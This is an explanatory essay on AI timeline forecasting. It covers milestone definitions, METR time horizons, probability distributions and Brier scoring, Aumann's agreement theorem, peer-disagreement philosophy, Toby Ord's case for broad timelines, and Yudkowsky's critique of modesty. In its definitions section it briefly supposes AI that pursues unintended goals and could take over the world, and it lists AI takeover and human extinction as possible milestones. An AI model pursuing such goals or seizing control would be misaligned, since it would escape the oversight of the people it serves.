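# How AI forecasters with short and long timelines disagree, and how they judge one another's reasoning

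## What short and long timelines mean, and how forecasts are stated and scored

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or begin to change the world in a stated way. People who have studied the question for years give answers ranging from a year or two away to several decades. A forecaster who puts much of her probability on the next few years has short timelines, and one who puts most of it a decade or more away has long timelines. The dates matter because people plan careers, research and laws around them.

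Forecasters also disagree about how to respond to their disagreement. Some hold that a person should give weight to every competent forecaster's view, whatever she concludes from her own arguments. Others think it is better to build a model of AI progress and stand by its results. More sceptical people start from how often similar things have happened, and distrust any probability that isn't based on such a record. This dispute is hard to follow without knowing a few terms, and some of the apparent disagreement comes from people using those terms differently.

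### The milestones

Forecasters can use the word "timeline" for the timing of different events. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six possible meanings: the arrival of an AI system with particular capabilities, an effect on the physical world, the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, AI research that runs without humans, a visible takeover by AIs, and human extinction. A forecaster could consistently expect AI to do all office work in 2028 and to bring large changes to farms and factories in 2040.

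Transformative AI is AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, though authors set the threshold differently. In the 2026 Forethought essay *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord uses the term for AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it were misaligned, meaning it pursued goals its makers did not intend.

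Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or beats skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. The boundary is vague. Ord mentions a February 2026 piece in *Nature* arguing that the leading systems already qualify. He would set the bar higher, but he grants that the matter is debatable. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers at the bottom can plan sensibly for the climb through it, although it becomes hard to say whether they are inside once they get close.

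The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI, defines some of its milestones by what a company would choose. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the Automated Coder as AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) focuses on a more demanding milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, which is AI so capable that the company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. No company will face exactly these choices, so people could still disagree about when either milestone is reached. A later milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), is AI that can match or beat the best human experts in almost every kind of cognitive work.

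People who give different median dates may not disagree, because they may be forecasting different milestones. On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, the median date for the first "weakly general" AI system was June 2028 as of June 2026, and about 1,700 people had answered the question. Anthony (2020) opened another question there, about the first "general AI system", which about 1,800 people had answered. A copy that Longterm Wiki stored in March 2026 shows a median of September 2032. According to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of Anthony's question on a rival site, the general system must, among other things, pass a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to identify it as a machine. The difference between the milestones could account for the whole four-year gap between the medians.

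Forecasters often use the time horizon for nearer targets. This is a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR gives a model a set of tasks, mostly in software, and knows or estimates how long each would take a skilled human. Models fail more often as the tasks get longer. METR fits a curve to the successes and failures to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, or 80% of the time. A model's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon, so forecasters have to state which one they mean. Both are measured in hours of human work, not in how long the AI runs.

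In May 2026 METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its chart, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that figure and a survey by the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which had asked when a model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours. The median expert answered 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Superforecasters, people chosen for their top accuracy in tournaments on mostly geopolitical questions, answered 2028. The groups were all forecasting the same event, so they do disagree, but their disagreement may be about performance on a test rather than in everyday work. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that benchmark tasks need clear pass-or-fail answers, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show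 AI handling much shorter tasks in messy everyday work.

### How to read a timeline distribution

A careful forecaster gives a probability distribution over the coming years rather than a single date. The median is the year by which she gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. The mode is the single most likely year. An 80% interval runs from the year by which she gives the event a 10% chance of having happened to the year by which she gives it a 90% chance.

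Ord examines the probability curve for TED-AI that Daniel Kokotajlo, head of the AI Futures Project, was publishing at the time. The curve peaks in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that TED-AI would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some year after 2050. The curve rises steeply and then falls slowly over decades, forming a long right tail. Most timeline distributions have this shape because AI cannot arrive in the past but could arrive at any point in the future, and their mode, or peak, usually falls before the median.

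Ord also divides the curve by US presidential term, with 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. Summarizing this as "Kokotajlo says 2030" loses most of the information. The curve gives a 63% chance that TED-AI will arrive by the end of the next term, a strong claim that many experts would reject. Ord suggests that an official who properly understood the curve would conclude that Kokotajlo has no idea when TED-AI will come, but admits that this undersells the forecast.

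Naming a single year also misleads people about when a forecast has failed. Ord remarks that most readers think they can complain once the named year arrives. But Kokotajlo gave a 73% chance that 2028 would end without TED-AI, so that outcome would not mean his forecast had failed. Many news outlets also reported *AI 2027*, the scenario he and his co-authors published in April 2025, as a precise prediction, though they meant it to illustrate an early arrival.

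Probability curves can overlap a good deal even when their medians are far apart. In 2023 Kokotajlo, the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and Ege Erdil, who co-founded the research group Epoch AI, each drew a curve for the year in which AI could replace 99% of the fully remote jobs that existed then. Ord points out that all three curves had the same lopsided shape, stretched by different amounts, and that much of their area overlapped. Kokotajlo has since moved his forecast later, and Erdil has moved his earlier.

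Many forecasts are also conditional. LEAP's median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI, as the panel defined it, would exist before 2100, and a median year of 2050 assuming that it would. An expert who held both views would give AGI by 2050 only a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5). Under the same assumption, LEAP reports a 75% chance by 2065, which becomes 60% (0.8 × 0.75) without it, so her unconditional median lies between 2050 and 2065. The AI Futures model assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, so a reader who expects governments to step in could accept the rest of the model and still forecast a later year.

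### Inside views, outside views and deference

A builder can estimate when a house will be ready by listing the remaining jobs and adding up the days. This is an inside view, an estimate from his own reasoning about the case before he gives weight to other people's opinions. He can also look up how long his last twenty houses took. That gives him an outside view, an estimate from a base rate, which is how often something happened in a reference class of similar cases. If two colleagues then give him later dates, and he moves his own date later because he respects their judgement, his new estimate is an all-things-considered view.

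Deference means changing an estimate because of who holds a different opinion, rather than because of their argument. The difficult case is disagreement with an epistemic peer, someone who is equally well informed and equally good at judging the question but has reached a different answer.

AI forecasters usually report a single number without showing these steps. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shows some of them. One of its methods needs an estimate of how fast the gain programmers get from AI is growing. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested that the gain doubles about every three and a half months. Kokotajlo used five months, partly in deference to two researchers who thought the growth was slower. The finished model gave a 70% chance of the Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and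 lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. He was adjusting for things the model leaves out, not for other people's opinions, but forecasters commonly use "all-things-considered" loosely to cover this kind of adjustment too.

The distinction matters when combining forecasts, because if two people have already adjusted their forecasts towards each other's, averaging their dates counts part of each opinion twice.

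### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is calibrated if the events she calls 70% likely happen 70% of the time. She is overconfident if her probabilities are more extreme, or her ranges narrower, than her results justify. For example, the true answer might fall outside her 80% intervals half the time instead of one time in five. A single forecast almost never reveals overconfidence, because it should still rain on one in ten of the days given a 10% chance of rain.

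The usual way to score a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score:

(p − outcome)²

Here p is the stated probability, and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a confident and completely wrong one scores 1, and a person who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

If seven of ten questions turn out "yes", a forecaster who said 70% every time scores 0.09 on each of the seven and 0.49 on each of the other three, for an average of 0.21. A forecaster who said 95% every time scores almost zero on each of the seven but about 0.90 on each of the three. Her average is 0.27, worse than the 0.25 she would have scored by saying 50% every time. Calibration is only part of skill. A forecaster who could tell the questions apart, and said 90% on the seven and 20% on the three, would average about 0.02.

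The formula also gives a forecaster her best expected score when she reports the probability she believes. If she believes the probability is q but reports p, her expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals q(1 − q) + (p − q)². Her report affects only the second term, which is smallest, at zero, when p equals q.

To score a timeline this way, one picks a date and reads the probability of arrival by that date off the curve. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%. If it has arrived by then, a forecaster at 65% scores 0.12 and one at 35% scores 0.42; if it has not, the scores are reversed. A forecaster with long timelines who said 2% would score 0.0004 if TED-AI had not arrived and 0.96 if it had. She could score very well year after year, but those scores are little evidence of whether her median of 2045 is accurate.

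### How far the words have moved, and the current forecasts

"Short" and "long" timelines have no fixed meaning. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in a 2025 essay that "long" timelines have become very short. In Ord's summary of her argument, before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people with short timelines expected advanced AI in about 10 to 20 years and wanted to start preparing because preparation might take that long. People with long timelines saw no sign that AGI would arrive in the next 30 years, if it came this century at all, and thought it was too early to work on controlling it. By early 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was calling AI on a par with "a country of geniuses" possible by 2026 or 2027 and almost certain by 2030, while many defenders of long timelines were predicting advanced AI in 10 or 20 years. Ord's median of 2038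 and Erdil's of 2045 would have counted as short under the old usage.

The newest forecasts with a stated date are these.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Median | Range | Stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures authors (Lifland and colleagues) | Superhuman AI Researcher, if no deliberate slowdown | 2027 | not given | November 2026 |
| AI Futures authors (Lifland and colleagues) | TED-AI, if no deliberate slowdown | not given | 35–65% chance before 2028 | November 2026 |
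| LEAP experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 | 2039 to 2065 (middle 50%) | April–May 2026 |
| LEAP superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 | not given | April–May 2026 |
| Metaculus users | First "weakly general" AI | June 2028 | November 2026 to March 2032 | June 2026 |
| Metaculus users (Longterm Wiki; range from Anthony) | First "general AI system" | September 2032 | October 2028 to June 2045 (as of October 2025) | March 2026 |
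| Toby Ord (Forethought) | Transformative AI | 2038 | 3 to 100 years away (80%) | 2026 |
| Ege Erdil (Forethought) | Full automation of remote work | 2045 | not given | quoted by Ord in 2026 |

The widths of the ranges can't be compared, because LEAP's range covers the middle 50% of the probability, Ord's covers the middle 80%, and Metaculus publishes its ranges without stating what share they cover.

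Some forecasts can be compared even though they define their milestones differently. TED-AI has to match top experts, while LEAP's AGI need only beat a professional at the 90th percentile, so TED-AI requires greater ability. Yet the AI Futures forecasters give TED-AI roughly even odds before 2028, while LEAP's median expert gave AGI only a 25% chance by 2039. LEAP also limits running costs and requires a majority of its panel to agree that AGI exists. Either condition could delay the date by some years, but they are unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

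The survey is also six months older, and the AI Futures authors changed their minds in between. In April, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. Those dates no longer fit their views, since an AI that replaces a company's researchers can presumably also replace its programmers. According to Zvi, Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 after METR reported on 5 November that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in that report as proprietary, so outsiders cannot check most of it. Zvi read the same report and puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below.

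## Giving weight to experts who disagree

Someone who has to plan around AI could give some weight to both the AI Futures authors and LEAP's experts if they can't show that either group is incompetent. The case for this starts from older work on a narrower question, whether two reasonable people can know each other's opinions and still disagree.

### Aumann's theorem

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior, and their estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge, the estimates must be equal. A prior is the probability a person starts from before seeing any evidence. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that she knows it, and so on without end. For example, two people who see a glass fall, and see each other watching, have common knowledge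 that it fell.

To prove this, let P be the smallest set of possibilities that both people commonly know to contain the truth. The first person's private information divides P into separate pieces. Her estimate is common knowledge, so she must give the same probability, q₁, whichever piece she is in. The event's probability given P is a weighted average of her probabilities in the pieces, so it is also q₁. The same reasoning about the second person gives q₂. Because they share a prior, the event has only one probability given P, so q₁ = q₂.

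Two people can know each other's estimates and still disagree. Aumann's example has four equally likely states, which we can picture as the faces of a four-sided die. Ann and Ben each estimate the probability that the die has landed on 1 or 4. Ann learns only whether the number is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), and Ben learns only whether it is a 4. Suppose the die lands on 1. Ann knows the number is 1 or 2, so her estimate is 1/2. Ben knows only that it isn't 4, so his is 1/3. Each can work out the other's estimate, but the estimates aren't common knowledge. For all Ben knows, the number is 3, in which case Ann wouldn't know whether his estimate was 1/3 or 1.

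If they talk, they come to agree. Ben announces 1/3, so Ann learns that the number is not 4. If she had seen "high", she would now know it was 3 and drop to 0. She stays at 1/2, so Ben learns that the number is low and moves up to 1/2. Both end at Ann's original estimate, not at the midpoint. The theorem implies that such people will agree, but it gives no reason to expect a compromise.

Aumann's second example is closer to forecasting. Two people start with no idea how a coin is weighted, and each tosses it once in private. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. The other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. Once they exchange figures, each can infer the other's toss, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other had, they would need further rounds of exchange before they agreed. A figure of 2/3 could come from one head in one toss or three heads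 in four, and a person who made four tosses may reasonably trust her own figure more. Readers of a published median of 2045 similarly can't tell from it how much evidence the forecaster had.

### Where AI forecasters fall short of the theorem

Aumann took the assumption of a shared prior from the economist John Harsanyi, who held that people with the same information have no rational ground for assigning different probabilities. Aumann thought his result might count against Harsanyi's view, since people who respect each other do disagree. He thought they might also disagree because each suspects the other of a systematic bias in handling evidence.

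AI forecasters seem to start from different priors. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) collected the written reasons that LEAP's panelists gave for their forecasts. One expert saw nothing in the two and a half years since ChatGPT's release to justify expecting rapid progress over the next five. Another called the last three years of progress "qualitatively immense" and thought that highly autonomous systems could follow. Both had the same public record, so telling each other their dates would not help them much. Aumann said that reconciling probabilities makes sense as a way of exchanging information, but not if people start from different priors.

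AI forecasters also lack common knowledge of one another's estimates. In Aumann's account, such knowledge arises when people tell each other their estimates and trust what they hear. But forecasters define their milestones differently, and some hold evidence that outsiders can't inspect. A published number may not be its author's considered opinion. One forecaster, replying online to Toby Ord's essay on timelines, said he usually gives a figure close to what his own reasoning suggests, leaving out most of his deference to others, so that people don't end up deferring to each other's deference.

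There is a little evidence on whether groups of forecasters converge anyway. The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panelists twice, about nine months apart, how much AI would affect society by 2040. They answered on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap roughly halved. The public's average barely moved, and its distance from the experts grew. The superforecasters may have been reacting to nine months of AI news rather than to the experts.

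### Disagreeing with an equal

Philosophers have asked what a person should do when these conditions don't hold and she knows only that someone as capable as she is has reached a different answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) covers the main positions. In 2007, Adam Elga and David Christensen both defended the equal-weight view, that she should give her peer's opinion as much weight as her own.

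In Christensen's example, two friends who are equally good at mental arithmetic work out what each diner owes on a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. Christensen thinks each should now find the two answers about equally likely. Either could discount the other's answer for an independent reason, such as that she had drunk more wine or hadn't checked her sum. But they can't argue that the other must be wrong because she got a different answer, since anyone could use that argument to dismiss any disagreement.

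The friends split their confidence between the two answers, and neither should start believing the answer is $44. Similarly, suppose one forecaster expects transformative AI in about 4 years and another in about 20. A third person who trusts them equally should give half the weight to each forecaster's probability distribution. She should not average their estimates and announce 12 years, which neither forecaster regards as especially likely.

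The steadfast view is that a person may keep her opinion when a peer disagrees. Thomas Kelly defended a version of it in 2005. He argued that when a competent person believes something because of certain evidence, her belief shows that the evidence is good but is not further evidence for the belief. Counting both would count the same evidence twice. In *Peer disagreement and higher-order evidence* (2010), Kelly objected that giving peers' opinions equal weight lets people make irrational beliefs reasonable merely by pooling them, and treats a person who read the evidence correctly no better than one who misread it. He proposed that the right response depends on both the original evidence and what people concluded from it.

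Kelly is surely right that two people who have both misread the data don't become reasonable by averaging their conclusions. But his view is harder for forecasters to apply to themselves, because those who have misread the evidence usually feel as sure as those who have read it well.

Another defence of standing firm appeals to private evidence. Peter van Inwagen suggested that a person may have an insight that she can't pass on to her opponent. An engineer who has spent months with an unreleased model might claim such an insight about AI. Richard Feldman replied with an example in which two people look out of a window, and one seems to see the dean on the lawn while the other sees nobody. Each has an experience that the other lacks, but both should still become less confident. By the same reasoning, the engineer should remember that an economist who has watched firms take ten years to adopt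 new software also has private experience.

All of this assumes that people can recognise their peers. In one example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two students know that when their maths answers differ, each of them is right 40% of the time and both are wrong the other 20%. No two AI forecasters have a record like that for the arrival of AGI, because it has not yet happened on any definition they share. Exact equals are rare in any case, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this may not matter much. It says that a person who has no good reason to think that she or her opponent is better placed should probably respond as she would to a peer.

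Another of their cases is closer to how confident forecasters behave. A man thinks his friend is as likely as he is to judge correctly whether the planet is warming. But he is so sure it is warming that, if she turned out to disagree, he would give himself a 95% chance of being right. He therefore regards her as an equal only as long as she agrees with him. This is reasonable for global warming, because he can point to a scientific consensus that exists independently of their disagreement, but someone who says the same about AGI in 2028 has no such consensus to support them.

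### Ord's case for broad timelines

Ord's Forethought essay applies this kind of thinking to AI. Both sides have brought their dates forward, but they still disagree widely. Ord argues that someone who puts almost all of her probability on the next four years has to believe that people who say 2045 are very unlikely to see things more clearly than she does. Between equals, he points out, the other person sees more clearly half the time. Many of the people who say 2045 also come from other fields, with evidence and rules of thumb she is poorly placed to judge. He concludes that most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones.

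Ord's second argument is that the experts' own curves are already broad. He again cites Kokotajlo's, which has an 80% interval from 2027 to past 2050. Ord treats an 80% interval as a fair statement of which dates a person finds credible. On that reading, Kokotajlo, one of the best-known advocates of short timelines, found anything from 1 to 25 years credible and gave a one-in-five chance that the true date would fall outside that range. A reader of the essay added that Kokotajlo's 80% interval for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, ran from 2027 to 2195.

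Other groups also give wide ranges. Epoch AI collected the leading estimates for transformative AI in 2023, and every one had an 80% interval at least 50 years wide. Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of AI researchers in 2022 and again in 2023, asking when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The researchers' combined forecasts had 80% intervals stretching from years to centuries, and their timelines became about 30% shorter between the two surveys. Since their answer changed that much in one year, a narrow range probably wouldn't have been justified.

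Ord's 80% interval, from 3 to 100 years away, is wider than Kokotajlo's. Ord puts the chance of arrival in the next five years at about one in five.

The two arguments are separate, because the first depends only on experts disagreeing with one another and the second only on individual experts being unsure. The second is now weaker. The AI Futures authors' November forecast for TED-AI puts a great deal of probability into little more than a year, so Kokotajlo's old curve may no longer show that even the short-timelines camp is unsure. The first argument gets stronger, though, unless the people with long timelines have moved just as far.

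Ord's advice against quoting a single year follows from the shape of these curves. Most people who hear "four years" will take it to mean three to five. If the named year passes without the predicted event, the public may dismiss the forecaster and everyone associated with him. Ord expects some of this to happen in 2027.

Some of the public argument over timelines may come from the same habit. One person says that AI could transform the world within a few years, meaning that the chance is large enough to worry about. Another says that it will more likely take 10 to 20 years than a few. Ord believes both statements, although the people making them sound like opponents.

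Several readers asked Ord what to say instead. One had been telling friends "between 2030 and 2040", which they found uselessly vague. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. Someone else proposed giving the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, since American colleges publish their applicants' test scores in roughly this form and families understand it.

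Readers also argued over whether *AI 2027* should have used a later year. One co-author replied that Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the writing began, and that he changed his mind when the draft was nearly finished. Another reader thought it was prudent to warn people about an early arrival even if the probability was below one half. That's a fair reason to write such a scenario, but a reader could still take the title for a prediction.

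Ord adds that wide uncertainty doesn't justify picking whichever date one likes best. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't plan as though it won't erupt, even though the experts agree that it probably won't.

### Two forecasters in one curve

Ord suggests that mixing the three curves that Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil drew in 2023 would be a reasonable choice for a reader. The effect of mixing can be shown with two forecasters who each describe the waiting time with a lognormal curve, meaning that the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. The first has a median of 4 years and the second a median of 20. Both curves have a log standard deviation of 1, so each forecaster gives about a two-thirds chance that the wait will be within a factor of 2.7 of her median.

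An equal mixture gives this probability of arrival within t years:

F(t) = ½ Φ(ln(t/4)) + ½ Φ(ln(t/20))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The mixture's median is √(4 × 20), or about 8.9 years, because on a log scale that point is as far above the first curve's median as it is below the second's. The 80% interval, which has to be solved for numerically, is 1.7 to 48 years. The table also includes a single lognormal curve with the same median and a log standard deviation of 1, which a forecaster might draw if she settled on a middle date and kept the usual width.

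| Curve | Median | 80% interval | Chance within 2 years | Chance of more than 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short forecaster | 4 years | 1.1 to 14 years | 24% | 1% |
| Long forecaster | 20 years | 5.6 to 72 years | 1% | 24% |
| Single curve with a middle date | 8.9 years | 2.5 to 32 years | 7% | 7% |
| Equal mixture | 8.9 years | 1.7 to 48 years | 13% | 13% |

Giving weight to experts who disagree can make early arrival more likely as well as late arrival, as the table shows. When the long forecaster gives her opponent equal weight, her chance of arrival within two years rises from 1% to 13%. The short forecaster's chance of a wait longer than 40 years rises by the same amount. Each also gives less probability to the extreme she favored, so the short forecaster's chance of arrival within two years falls from 24% to 13%. The mixture puts almost twice as much probability on both extremes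 as the single curve does. A government that expects AGI in 20 years but gives weight to experts with shorter timelines therefore has to prepare more for the next two years.

The spread of the mixture has two sources. Each forecaster is uncertain, and the forecasters disagree with each other. The law of total variance separates these:

total variance = average variance within forecasters + variance between forecasters' means

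On the log scale, each forecaster's distribution has a variance of 1. The two centres each lie ½ ln 5, or about 0.80, from the midpoint, so the variance between them is 0.65. The forecasters' own uncertainty therefore accounts for 61% of the total variance, and their disagreement for 39%. In years, the split is 85% to 15%, because the tail of the long-timeline forecaster's distribution extends so far into the future that it accounts for most of the total. Anyone who reports a split like this should state the scale.

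Murphy and colleagues made the same calculation for LEAP's experts. Most questions asked each expert for a median and for 25th and 75th percentiles. The researchers fitted a curve to each expert's answers, pooled the curves and divided up the variance. Across all the questions that let people express uncertainty, 49% of the variance came from individual forecasters' own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between forecasters.

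One of those questions was what share of American work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. The median expert said 18%. A quarter of experts gave medians of 9% or less, and a quarter gave 30% or more. The middle half of the pooled curve ran from 7.3% to 34.6%, and 53% of its variance came from each forecaster's own uncertainty rather than from disagreement between forecasters.

These questions were about percentages and amounts in fixed years, so LEAP's split can't be compared directly with one for waiting times. As a rough guide, though, it suggests the two imaginary forecasters agree too much. Their medians differ by a factor of 5, but an even split on the log scale would require a factor of about 7.4.

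An even split also means that adopting one good expert's whole curve leaves out about half of the variation, as does collecting the experts' medians and ignoring their ranges. The split was less even among members of the public, with only 37% of the variation in their forecasts coming from within individuals. They disagreed with one another more than their own ranges would suggest.

### Does deference lengthen a forecast?

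The forecaster who keeps deference out of his published figures agreed with most of Ord's essay but doubted that it should change his dates much. He gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five. He said that deferring to others made his curve a bit wider and its median somewhat later, but that the difference was small. It also raised his probability of a very early arrival.

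In the equal mixture, by contrast, the short forecaster's median more than doubles, from 4 years to 8.9. His claim requires unequal weights. If the short forecaster gives her own curve 80% of the weight and the long forecaster's 20%, her median rises only from 4 years to 5.2, while the late end of her 80% interval moves from 14 years to 27. With these weights, deference mostly has the effect he described. But it would not raise the probability she gives to a very early arrival unless she also deferred to someone with shorter timelines than hers.

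Someone who has studied AI progress full-time for years could defend giving her own forecast 80% of the weight when the other forecast comes from a casual survey respondent. She would need a further reason to do the same when the other forecaster is Erdil or Cotra, and that reason can't depend on their having reached a different answer.

He also disagreed with Ord about what to do. He thought most people should work on short timelines even if their curves are broad, because such work is more neglected, is easier to target while the world is still much like today's, and matters more if early arrival is more dangerous. Ord recommends hedging against an early arrival but thinks the people already working on AI risk may be hedging too much. His example is writing a book, which takes about five years to have an effect. With a one-in-five chance that AI comes first, the book keeps 80% of its expected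 value. On his critic's numbers, which are probably for an earlier milestone than Ord's, it would keep only half. Two people could agree on the same curve and still disagree about whether to write the book, depending on how much more they think work is worth in the early scenarios.

Ord's range of 3 to 100 years may be wide partly because it includes doubt about what counts as transformative AI, as well as doubt about when it will arrive. His essay gives three signs that AI is transformative: it has the power to take over the world, it has doubled the pace of progress, and it has made half of all people permanently unemployable. Readers objected that these could happen years apart, and that people might argue for years about whether AI had the power to take over. Ord agreed that the signs are vague but knew of no sharper definition that would serve the same purpose. A precise milestone, such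 as AI able to do 99% of remote jobs, leads forecasters to argue about the last 1%, which may only be jobs that the law reserves for humans. That is a reasonable defence of using a loose definition for planning.

### Choosing whom to count

Critics of deference object that advice to defer to experts leaves open the hard question of who the experts are. A person who defers to Metaculus users will get a date nearly two decades earlier than one who defers to LEAP's experts. The two groups use different definitions, but the choice of group probably matters as well. Choosing who is on a panel largely determines its date. In the lognormal example, a panel of three forecasters with short timelines and one with a long timeline has a median of 5.6 years, while a panel of three long and one short has a median of 14.

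An expert's profession seems to make little difference to their forecasts. Murphy and colleagues compared computer scientists, economists, people in industry and people in policy on every question where a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress. Only 32 of 408 comparisons, or 7.8%, showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%. The groups were small, so the survey could have missed modest differences. Still, the result fits poorly with Ord's suggestion that other fields bring insights of their own, because any such insights don't move the fields' forecasts in noticeably different directions.

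Including the heads of AI companies would make a larger difference. LEAP described a "rapid" scenario for 2030 in which AI compresses years of research into days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer. Several company heads have predicted something similar. The average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and gave 28% to a "slow" scenario in which AI remains a useful assistant. A panel that gives the company heads half the weight will have much shorter timelines than one that leaves them out. The company heads know things about unreleased models that others don't, and they also profit when people believe in fast progress.

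The philosopher Alvin Goldman described five kinds of evidence an outsider can use when experts disagree: the arguments each side gives, how many other experts agree, what qualified people think of each expert, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. Several of these are weak for AI timelines. Agreement among experts counts for less when some have copied others, and no expert has a track record of forecasting AGI decades ahead.

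The critics are right that no panel is neutral, but a forecaster who ignores everyone else has also chosen a panel, one that gives all the weight to herself. The more sceptical of the two panels above still puts the chance of arrival within two years at 7%, while a forecaster with long timelines who relies only on her own view puts it at 1%. A person can be unsure how to weigh the experts and still know that 1% is too low, provided that at least one forecaster in four with short timelines deserves to be on the panel.

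### What needless width costs

A broad forecast can appeal to forecasters for the wrong reason, which is that it protects them from embarrassment. An equal mixture of two different forecasts always has a worse expected Brier score than whichever of the two is correct. On whether AI will arrive within ten years, the short-timeline forecaster gives 82%, the long-timeline forecaster gives 24% and the equal mixture gives 53%. If the short-timeline forecast is correct, its expected score is 0.15 and the mixture's is 0.23, where lower is better. If the long-timeline forecast is correct, its expected score is 0.18 and the mixture's is 0.27.

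A reader who doesn't know which forecaster to trust should still choose the mixture. Its expected score is 0.25, which is better than the 0.33 for backing either forecaster alone. If she is 75% sure that the short forecaster's curve is right, backing that forecaster and mixing the two equally both have an expected score of 0.24. Weighting them three to one in that forecaster's favor improves the score to 0.22. Equal weights are therefore best only when she has no reason to think one forecaster is more likely to be right.

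Mixing forecasts has another drawback, even when every forecaster is good. Murphy and colleagues caution that their pooled curve is not necessarily the most accurate way to combine forecasts, and cite a proof by Ranjan and Gneiting that mixing well-calibrated forecasts produces a miscalibrated one. Aumann's coin shows how this happens. Suppose that both people toss once in private and both see heads. Each correctly says 2/3, so the average of their forecasts is also 2/3. But two heads in two tosses justify 3/4. The average is too close to 1/2 because it ignores that each person has seen a toss the other hasn't.

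Over many such coins, each person alone would have an expected Brier score of 0.222. Averaging their two forecasts improves this to 0.213. Telling each other what they saw, and working out the probability from both tosses, improves it to 0.208. Averaging takes no effort, but the two have to discuss their evidence to get the rest of the improvement. AI forecasters can do the same only if some of them have formed their own views from evidence that the others haven't already used.

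## Reasoning from one's own model of AI progress

Some forecasters make a point of building their own model of AI progress. They publish what it implies and change their views only slightly when well-informed people disagree. Their reasoning comes partly from an older argument about when an outsider is justified in deciding that the experts are wrong.

### The case against modesty

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has warned about the dangers of AI for two decades. His book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) criticizes epistemic modesty, which one reviewer loosely describes as reluctance to believe that one knows better than the average person.

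The chapter *Inadequacy and modesty* introduces the idea with a dispute over the Bank of Japan, whose policy some economics bloggers thought was plainly mistaken. A modest person would suspect that she, not the professionals, had missed something, and would look for reasons the bank might be right, such as Japan's ageing population or large public debt. Yudkowsky thinks she is allowed to conclude that the bank is wrong, as long as she checks her conclusion against events and revises it when they contradict it.

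Yudkowsky's main argument against modesty is that it means discarding evidence. A defender of modesty asked him to think of each person's brain as a black box that produces opinions. Everyone received a box at random, so nobody may assume that theirs is better than average. Yudkowsky replied that he knows much more about his box than how he got it. He has studied probability theory and common errors of reasoning, and has seen how his own and other people's judgements turned out. In his view, people estimating their own accuracy should use everything they know about how they reason.

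The usual objection is that any crackpot could say the same. Yudkowsky accepts this, but thinks no rule of reasoning can be made safe from misuse. He imagines that a third of the people who believe they are awake are dreaming. If a person's only evidence were her belief that she is awake, she would have to put the chance that she is dreaming at one in three. But someone who is awake has better evidence, even if a dreamer would claim to have it too.

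The example shows that it can be reasonable to rely on evidence that deluded people also claim to have, but it doesn't show whether a particular forecaster has such evidence or is deluded.

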